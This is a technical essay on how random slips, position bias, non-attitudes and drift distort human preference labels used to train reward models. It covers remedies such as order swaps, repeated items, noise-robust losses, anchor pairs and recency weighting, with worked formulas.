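In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again in 74% of the pairs where they had first called it "much" better, and in 59% of those where they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their model. If every participant had held a firm preference, these figures would imply slip rates of about 15% and 29%. With only 46 pairs in one group and 29 in the other, the difference could be due to chance.

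Repeat rates also depend on how close the pairs are. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will repeat their answer 50% of the time when Δ is 0, 61% when Δ is 1 and 91% when Δ is 3. An annotator who receives many close pairs will therefore look less reliable than an equally careful colleague who receives clear ones. We can compare annotators' self-consistency fairly only if they judge the same pairs, or pairs of similar difficulty.

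People also contradict themselves when the question changes form. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two students judged each pair, and each of them both rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and picked the better response or neither. An annotator's ratings implied the same answer as their direct comparison (first, second or no preference) 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing the same pair directly (59%).

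Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not in the other. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs remain ambiguous when the question format changes. A list of tied pairs would therefore depend on the question used to compile it.

Some judgements are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. However, these ratings measure similarity rather than preference, and someone can be sure that two answers are alike without knowing which is better.

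### When guesses favour one side

Now suppose an annotator guesses on 20% of comparisons, and 80% of the guesses go to the response on the left. If p is the frequency with which they would choose the left response when judging properly, the observed frequency is

0.8p + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8p + 0.16.

The left response wins 50% of the time when p = 0.34/0.8 = 42.5%, so the annotator looks indifferent when the left response is worse by ln(0.575/0.425) = 0.30 in Δ. When the two responses are equally good, the left one wins 56% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.24 higher.

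Showing each pair in both orders fixes this. When response A is on the left, the annotator picks it with frequency 0.8p + 0.16, where p now refers to A. When A is on the right, A gets only 20% of the guesses, so the frequency is 0.8p + 0.04. The average of the two frequencies is 0.8p + 0.10, which is 50% exactly when p is 50%.

The average has the same form as the formula for random slips, with ε = 0.1. Swapping the order turns a directional error into a random one, but preferences still look weaker than they are. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of language models choosing between texts, likewise concludes that when both orders are shown, the position bias that remains is a pull towards 50%.

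Swapping sides can also create false ties, because an annotator who always clicks left then picks each response half the time. The developer can detect this only by recording which response was on which side.

On average, human annotators seem to favour one response position only weakly, if at all. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with three people per pair and the sides assigned at random. They found no bias towards either side, though nearly 3,000 judgements would probably have been enough to detect an average lean of three percentage points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, has a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. Its creators suggest that annotators may be swayed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference*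 (2025) also found a slight imbalance, with the same two possible causes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's design helps to separate these causes. Their annotators preferred the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%. When they rated responses one at a time, with no left or right, the first responses got the top mark 23% of the time and the second responses 16%, so the first responses were probably just better.

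An average near zero can hide strong individual habits that cancel out. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators picked option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Better options may have appeared as A more often, but that would not explain such a wide range if everyone judged similar pairs. Annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

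Language models used as judges are far more sensitive to order. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a model's agreement with human choices rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people had chosen was shown second instead of first.

Such a bias can make an evaluator look excellent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a model that seemed to identify the preferred reply in 94.9% of test pairs from HH-RLHF. The test had always put the preferred reply first, and in 75.8% of pairs the model favoured whichever reply came first in both orders. The paper separates the two influences with a pair of formulas. If s(c, r) is the model's score when reply c comes before reply r, and a positive score favours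 the first reply, then

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

For scores of 1.5 and 0.9, the content part is 0.3 and the order part is 1.2. The scores slightly favor c, but order affects them four times as much as content does.

If a developer has already collected data in a fixed order, a later batch in random order can help correct for the effect of position. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers rated AI output on job tasks, used a randomised batch of ratings to estimate this effect, then adjusted the earlier ratings.

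### Do the answers express preferences at all?

Averaging over slips and sides assumes that there is a preference underneath. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should check this before they decide how to combine people's answers. They distinguish four types of response:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no view and answers because the task requires it.
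- **Constructed preference:** the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording may produce a different view.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task.
- **Genuine preference:** the annotator has a real view, although it may not be fully settled.

They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair faulty tasks, and train on genuine preferences.

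Four checks are meant to distinguish these. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer. Framing consistency is the share on which their answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and order consistency is the share on which it stays the same when the order is changed. Cross-item consistency measures whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent with each other. None of these checks detects that annotators mean different things by "helpful" if each applies their own meaning consistently.

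According to Ghafouri and colleagues, temporal consistency near 50% in pairwise comparisons probably indicates non-attitudes. But an annotator who has read both responses and finds them equally good will also score near 50% if they must pick a winner. A tie option makes the check more useful because that annotator can declare a tie both times and be consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their ideas on two existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 candidate pairs of near-identical prompts, they found 136 where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. This count overstates the inconsistency, because an appendix shows that only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply. In most of the others, the person was scoring two different replies.

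In 44 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

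These proportions describe only answers that were already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators in general. The classification also relies on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their criteria for a non-attitude.

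PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings of similar prompts, including three pairs they considered equivalent. On those three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Two of the pairs illustrate the difference between random and directional errors. Both versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software received average ratings of about 49, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, because the rewording raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. For two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that gap between the averages. However, the two requests may not be fully equivalent.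 Only the first asks for steps to increase reactivity "rapidly" while "ignoring alarms", which an annotator could reasonably consider more dangerous.

All of these data are ratings, which can be inconsistent even when pairwise choices are consistent. Suppose an annotator scores two replies 60 and 50 on one occasion and 85 and 75 on another. Both scores rise by 25 points, but the first reply scores higher each time. Equal ratings can also hide preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms therefore can't be used as error rates for pairwise comparisons.

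A fluent explanation of a choice is also weak evidence of a stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then justify their picks. On four trials each, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to report the switch in 91% of these trials, and some praised the response they had turned down. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people may have trusted the page, which no longer showed the two responses side by side, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch.

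### Noise or minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer filters out inconsistent annotators. For this they needed a score for each person in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings.

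The ratio is near 1 if the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, and well below 1 if the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size and rated similar numbers of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

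The paper also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. To simulate small annotation projects, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be both counts combined (28 of about 150 prompts) or the first count alone (17 of about 91). If it combines both, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

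A more basic problem is that the ratio can penalise people for making distinctions. Suppose two annotators each rate half of all prompts 90 and half 10. On five self-harm prompts, the first gives 90 every time, for a ratio of 0. The second gives 90 to three requests for methods and 10 to two questions about prevention, for a ratio of about 1.2. The second annotator looks worse than random, yet might give the same ratings if asked again. They also look more permissive, averaging 58 on this theme instead of 90. Part of the link between inconsistency and low harm ratings could therefore come from people who judge the request rather than the topic. A developer who removed these annotators would lose a minority view, or possibly the most careful readers.

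Some evidence suggests that the ratio depends more on the topic than on the annotator. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between topics account for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008). Annotators' age, politics, education and other traits had almost no predictive value. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by these checks produces a better reward model.

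Filtering annotators by how much they agree with each other is riskier still. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, up to five annotators judged each item, and the developers kept the three who agreed most. They also dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. This raised the agreement score for helpfulness to 0.706, but removing people who disagree is bound to raise measured agreement.

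The same rule would exaggerate majorities if applied to pairwise choices. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer K. In a random group of five annotators, at least three would prefer K 84% of the time, and the three who agree most with each other would then all choose K. The filtered data would show K winning 84% of judgements instead of 70%, and Δ would rise from 0.85 to 1.64. An even split would stay even across the whole dataset, but it wouldn't be visible in any single item because the three judgements kept would be unanimous.

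An older approach used reward models to find suspect labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the winners recorded in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models of the time. In 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight models scored the recorded winner higher, and in another 18.7%, only one to three did. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the recorded winner suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs.

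A label could disagree with a committee of models because the models share blind spots, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Among pairs where no model agreed with the label and most of the new annotators also rejected it, they attributed 64% to mislabelling. Where the three annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling accounted for only 2%. The main causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%). Removing labels therefore corrects errors in the first group but discards real differences of opinion in the second.

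### What each remedy can correct

| Remedy | Random slips | Favouring one side | Favouring length or certain wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show how common they are | No help if the order stays fixed | No help |
| Order swaps | No help | Remove it from the average | No help |
| Annotator weights | Reduce their influence | Help only if biased people get low weights | Help only if biased people get low weights |
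| Noise-robust loss | Corrects them if the error rate is known | Can make it worse | Can make it worse |

Repeating some items adds little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to rank annotators by consistency. An annotator who matches their earlier answer in 16 of 20 repeats could have a true self-consistency anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Repeats can also correct some slips. If an annotator has a firm preference and slips 20% of the time, taking the majority of three answers halves the error rate to about 10%. But if an annotator truly chooses one response 60% of the time, the same rule exaggerates that preference to 65%.

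To correct for order bias in a particular pair, a developer needs two judgements of it, one in each order. Randomising the sides needs no extra judgements and prevents a bias across the whole dataset, but any one label can still come from an annotator who guessed by picking the left-hand response. Swapping matters less when there is little bias to remove. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the order of options brought language-model judges closer to human ratings only if they had been strongly biased before.

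Weighting multiplies each annotator's contribution to the loss by a reliability score. Suppose half the annotators slip 5% of the time and half slip 35% of the time, on a pair with a true choice frequency of 90%. Their observed frequencies are 86% and 62%, or 74% overall. Weighting each person by 1 − 2ε, where ε is their slip rate, raises the overall figure to 80%. This is still well short of 90% because even the better annotators slip. Weighting can also bias the result if reliable and unreliable annotators prefer different answers. In the earlier example of K and C, people who preferred C slipped more often, so giving them less weight would move the result further from an even split.

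A noise-robust loss builds the slips into the model instead. For random slips, one version replaces the predicted probability with the probability of the recorded answer:

loss = −log [ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + e^(−Δ))]

If ε is 0.2 and the better response wins 74% of the time, this loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 90%, which is the correct value after accounting for label errors. The loss also limits the damage from a single bad label. When the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects (Δ = −3), the size of the gradient with respect to Δ falls from 0.95 without the correction to 0.12 with it. With separate error rates for the two groups in the K and C example, the correction would restore the even split without discarding any annotators.

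Choosing ε is difficult. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, a 90% preference appears in the data as 82%, above the 80% maximum that the loss allows. No finite Δ fits, so training keeps widening the gap. The developer can estimate the rate from pairs with an obvious winner, because a label against that winner is probably a slip, but people may slip more often on hard pairs.

Accuracy tests may not reveal that a correction is needed. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels randomly reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing 16% halved the average reward difference for the smaller model, and it took 33% to do the same for the larger one. This fits the formula for random slips, which shrink reward differences without changing which response scores higher.

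Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the largest reward differences did limited harm, while reversing those with the smallest nearly destroyed what the models had learned. This is surprising if the winners of close pairs are nearly arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues' relabelling suggested. Wu attributes the result to close pairs having a disproportionate influence on training. The test also reversed every label in the chosen group, a systematic error much harsher than mistakes scattered among close pairs.

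Losses designed for random slips can make directional errors worse. In the example of left-hand guesses, the left response wins 56% of true ties, which corresponds to a difference of 0.24 in a Bradley–Terry model. Correcting for random slips with ε = 0.1 raises the estimated win rate to 57.5% and the difference to 0.30. To the objection that richer noise models could account for such patterns, Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the tools exist, but that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and extra parameters don't distinguish the two.

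If annotators tend to favour one side, the developer can add an extra parameter, a constant b, to Δ whenever a response appears on the left, and estimate b along with the scores. But this requires knowing which response was on the left, and the HH-RLHF records don't include that.

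## When judgements shift during data collection

Preference data can take months to collect, and annotators may judge the last comparison differently from the first, which is called drift. An annotator's standards may change, so that someone who liked gentle feedback in January prefers blunt feedback by March. An annotator may also keep the same standards but need a larger difference before preferring one response. Even if the annotators stay the same, the labels can change because the developer switches to newer models or rewrites the instructions.

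Pairwise comparisons avoid some of this, because an annotator who marks both responses down equally still picks the same winner. But Ou and colleagues warn that people may change what they are looking for partway through a task, which affects comparisons as well as ratings.

### How pooling creates a tie

Suppose every annotator picks the kind answer K over the candid answer C 80% of the time in the first month and 20% of the time in the second. If both months have the same number of judgements, K wins 50% overall. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a reward difference of 1.39 from the first month's data, −1.39 from the second month's and 0 from the combined data. The combined data meet the choice-frequency criterion for indifference, although the annotators had a clear preference in each month.

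Repeated judgements can reveal the change. Two answers from the same person agree 68% of the time if they come from the same month (0.8² + 0.2²) and 32% if they come from different months, whereas an indifferent annotator's answers would agree 50% of the time in both cases. If the developer has recorded the dates, about ten judgements a month are enough to detect a change this large with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

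Most pairs receive only one judgement, so a developer would have to check across many pairs whether kinder answers win less often as data collection goes on. Even this check is impossible with the HH-RLHF records because they have no dates.

Pooling also understates preferences that never reverse. If a response wins 95% of the time in one month and 60% in the next, the combined rate of 77.5% gives a reward difference of 1.24, while the average of the two monthly differences is 1.67.

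### When the tie threshold moves

In Rao and Kupper's model, raising θ from 1.5 to 3 raises the tie rate for equally good responses from 20% to 50%. A developer who watched only the tie rate might conclude that the responses had become more alike. With θ fixed at 3, the tie rate would rise by the same amount if the reward difference between responses shrank from about 2.3 to zero.

Repeated judgements of one pair can separate these explanations. When the responses are equal and θ is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time. When they differ by 2.3 and θ is 3, the better one wins 77% of the time and the worse one 3%. But if the developer pools results from many pairs, with the better response on the left half the time, each side wins 40% of the time in both cases.

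A moving threshold can also make an unchanged difference in quality appear to shrink or grow, depending on how the developer treats ties. The table shows a pair with a true reward difference of 1.

| θ | Win / tie / loss | Estimate counting ties as half-wins | Estimate dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64% / 16% / 20% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 0.77 | 1.47 |

As Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, annotators marked more and more pairs "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's researchers attributed this to better responses, which is plausible, but the same trend could have appeared if annotators had become more willing to use the label.

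Fatigue can lower the tie rate without any change in the annotator's threshold. In the model, ln θ is the threshold relative to the random error in the annotator's perception. If fatigue doubles that error, ln θ halves, so a θ of 3 becomes 1.73 and the tie rate for equal pairs falls from 50% to 27%. The tired annotator perceives differences that aren't there and reports them as preferences. A steady tie rate doesn't guarantee steady care either. In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, accuracy fell during the session while the tie rate showed no trend.

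### Judging against recent examples

How good a response seems may depend on what else the annotator has read. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people's ratings are a compromise between two principles. Under the range principle, people rate an item by its position between the worst and best items they have seen. Under the frequency principle, they rate it by its rank, which makes them use each part of the scale equally often. Range–frequency theory takes a weighted average:

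J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

J is the judgement, R is the item's position in the range and F is its position in the ranking, all from 0 to 1. In experiments, w is usually about 0.5.

Suppose an annotator has been reading responses from weak models, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10. Responses of quality 6 and 7 get judgements of 0.6 and 0.7. The developer then switches to stronger models, with quality spread evenly from 5 to 9. The same two responses now get 0.25 and 0.5. Both seem worse, but the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.25.

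The theory therefore predicts that annotators will still prefer the better response, because R and F both rise with quality, but will declare fewer ties between the same responses. An annotator who names a winner whenever two judgements differ by more than 0.15 would tie this pair in the first period and prefer the better response in the second. New pairs from stronger models may also be closer in quality, which would push the tie rate back up. If the gaps shrink in the same proportion as the range, the two effects cancel. The rise in near-ties at Meta suggests that annotators' adjustment to the new range, if any, did not fully offset the smaller gaps.

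The effect can still occur when there are a few bad responses. Suppose quality still runs from 0 to 10, but 80% of responses are spread evenly between 6 and 8. The gap between qualities 6 and 7 is 0.1 by range and 0.4 by rank, which average to 0.25. If the other responses are spread evenly over the rest of the scale, the gap between qualities 2 and 3 falls to about 0.06. Annotators would see more difference between good responses and less between bad ones.

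Parducci's theory concerns ratings on a single scale. If annotators applied its range principle to accuracy and warmth separately, their choices could reverse when the range of either quality changed. Suppose they weight the two qualities equally, and reply X is two points more accurate while reply Y is four points warmer. When both qualities range over ten points, X's lead counts as 0.2 and Y's as 0.4, so annotators choose Y. If stronger models then narrow the range of accuracy to four points, X's lead counts as 0.5 while Y's is still 0.4, so they choose X. Pooling judgements from before and after the change could make the replies look tied, even though annotators had a preference in each period.

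To test these predictions, researchers could assign annotators at random to read either weak or strong responses first, then give everyone the same pairs.

### Evidence from repeated judgements

Grading can change an annotator's standards by bringing new criteria to mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". The people they studied needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but worked out some of those criteria while grading. If an annotator first realises on the fortieth response that sources matter, they have judged the previous 39 without considering sources.

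Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's choices changed between sessions. In each session, participants made 60 choices between hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the facts shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they went against their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient was better than the other in several respects.

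Someone who flipped a coin every time would give their less common answer only 34% to 38% of the time, because researchers identify the more common answer after seeing the results. The 20% figure is therefore more than half the rate expected from random choice. Some participants may have been indifferent but had to pick a patient anyway.

The stronger evidence of drift comes from models the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, whereas random slips at a constant rate would lower agreement by the same amount regardless of the gap. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't separate drift from slips in this way because it had only one follow-up session. However, more than 800 other people in the kidney study passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and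 they may have been less consistent than those who returned.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) also found signs of drift between batches of labels. Two annotators labelled uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each later relabelled 80 early items without knowing which ones were repeats. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

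The more consistent annotator called 5.6% of uses in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, and the other annotator's rate barely changed. There were too few repeats to confirm the jump, because a rise of 4.4 percentage points would change only three or four labels out of 80. The items appeared in random order, so the jump should have affected different groups of papers about equally. Developers comparing models would get similar protection by mixing pairs from different models at random.

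Ratings may be steadier within a short session. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people each rate up to 20 pairs of chatbot responses, either as text or as speech. Average ratings showed no trend over the session, although people worked faster, with those reading text taking roughly 40% less time on the last pair than at the start. The researchers interpret the faster pace as growing efficiency. Steady averages don't show whether people became more willing to declare ties.

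Their study also suggests that changing how outputs are presented can change the labels. Among people who named a winner, those reading text rated the two responses an average of 41.7 points apart on a 100-point scale, compared with 27.9 for those listening to speech. The higher-rated response was the same in both formats for only 53 of 100 prompts. A developer who added speech halfway through a project and pooled the labels could create false ties between responses whose words had not changed.

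Rewording the instructions can also change annotators' judgements. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. Lower agreement doesn't show which way their judgements moved, but some instructions have a predictable effect. For example, adding a tiebreaker should reduce ties.

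### Anchor pairs and session thresholds

An anchor pair is a comparison that the developer repeats in every batch. Because its two responses never change, different judgements across batches suggest a change in the annotators or the instructions.

| What changed | Answers on anchor pairs | Answers on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' standards | Some winners change | Similar responses gain or lose |
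| Readiness to declare ties | The tie rate changes, but the better response stays ahead | The tie rate changes in the same direction |
| Outputs | Little or no change | Win and tie rates change |
| Instructions | A sudden change when the new version starts | A sudden change at the same time |

To confirm that new instructions caused a change, the developer can keep some randomly chosen annotators on the old version for a few weeks.

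Small changes take many repeated judgements to detect. Detecting a rise in ties from 30% to 40% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 360 judgements of anchor pairs in each period. A developer can reach that number by combining judgements from several annotators, but will then miss changes in individual annotators that cancel each other out.

To measure an annotator's threshold for calling a tie, the developer needs anchor pairs whose responses differ but are nearly equal in quality. Identical responses are useful for checking attention, but almost everyone would tie them whatever their threshold. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgements of identical responses.

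Anchors also become less reliable over time. Annotators may remember them, and responses from last year's models may look worse beside new ones, as range–frequency theory predicts. Developers can replace a few anchors at a time, so that each batch shares some with the batches before and after it.

If the anchors are equally good and a share t of the judgements are ties, Rao and Kupper's model gives

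θ = (1 + t)/(1 − t).

A tie rate of 20% gives a θ of 1.5, and a rate of 50% gives 3. Using the right θ for each session recovers a reward difference of 1 from both rows of the earlier table. But if standards have changed so that the anchors now differ by 1, a true θ of 3 produces only 42% ties, and the formula gives a θ of about 2.4 instead. Fitting scores and thresholds together can avoid this error if each session has enough repeats to estimate both.

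Comparing only judgements made close together is another way to limit drift. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses scores that people give continuously while watching an AI agent act. It converts these scores into pairwise preferences within windows of ten scores, or about five seconds, and treats differences below 5% of the total feedback range as no preference. Slow drift has little effect within such a short window. However, the researchers chose the 5% threshold themselves, and the method does not directly compare behaviour at the start of a session with behaviour at the end.

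### Giving recent labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed direct preference optimisation so that older labels count for less. They multiply each label's loss by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the current time step, t is the step at which the annotator gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If each step is a month and γ is 0.5, last month's labels have a weight of 1, those from the month before 0.5, and those from the month before that 0.25.

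In the K and C example, these weights lower K's overall win rate from 50% to 40%. The model now learns a mild preference for C, but annotators currently pick K only 20% of the time. Lowering the weighted rate to 25% would require a γ of about 0.09, which nearly discards the first month's data.

Discounting also wastes data when preferences are stable. With equal numbers of labels each month and a γ of 0.5, many years of data give an estimate about as precise as three fully weighted months. A γ of 0.9 raises this to 19 months.

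Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift, for instance by switching from one reward model to another partway through the labels. It outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. This shows that the method can follow a known change, but not that recent human labels are better than older ones. An annotator may have been most tired when giving the most recent labels. The method also uses the same γ for every prompt, although judgements about tone may change faster than judgements about arithmetic.

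*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep updating language models, describes methods that balance new preference data against behaviour the model has already learned. It argues that developers must also decide which values to preserve when old and new preferences conflict.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers current preferences from a few examples, without retraining. The model also uses people's response times, and the paper reports a theoretical result that these supply information needed to recover the underlying reward. But response times can also drift, as they did when Broukhim and colleagues' participants sped up with practice. If a model treats quick choices as strong preferences, its estimates of preference strength could rise when people are only getting used to the task.

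### When a new judgement should replace the old one

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. These participants may have settled on a principle or been saving effort, and their choices alone can't show which.

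People have better grounds for revising a judgement after they have acted on a response. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate conversations with chatbots, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight people, who rated 71 of the conversations a second time. Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to reasons such as checking other sources or reconsidering their options. With so few participants, and several other qualities rated as well, a p-value of 0.045 is too weak to establish a general decline in trust. Still, checking a response against other sources is a good reason to change a rating.

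A bad outcome does not always justify replacing the earlier label. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed a year ago, the response was already wrong when the user first rated it, so the later rating should replace the first. If the restaurant was open but the meal happened to be bad, the first rating may better reflect the quality of the response.

A developer can check whether an annotator has thought through a revision by showing them both of their answers, asking which one they stand by and why, and repeating the comparison a few days later. The new label should replace the old one if the annotator identifies something they had missed or have since learned, and gives the new answer again. An explanation alone is not enough, because many of the participants in Wu's experiment justified choices they hadn't made.

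If an annotator changes their answer without a reason, the developer should keep both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they also cite Philip Converse's 1964 research on political surveys, in which some people's answers months apart were almost unrelated. Repeating the question more times can help distinguish a weak preference from no preference. If the developer has changed the instructions, the old label may still be correct under the old rules, so the developer should collect a new judgement and not count the difference as inconsistency.
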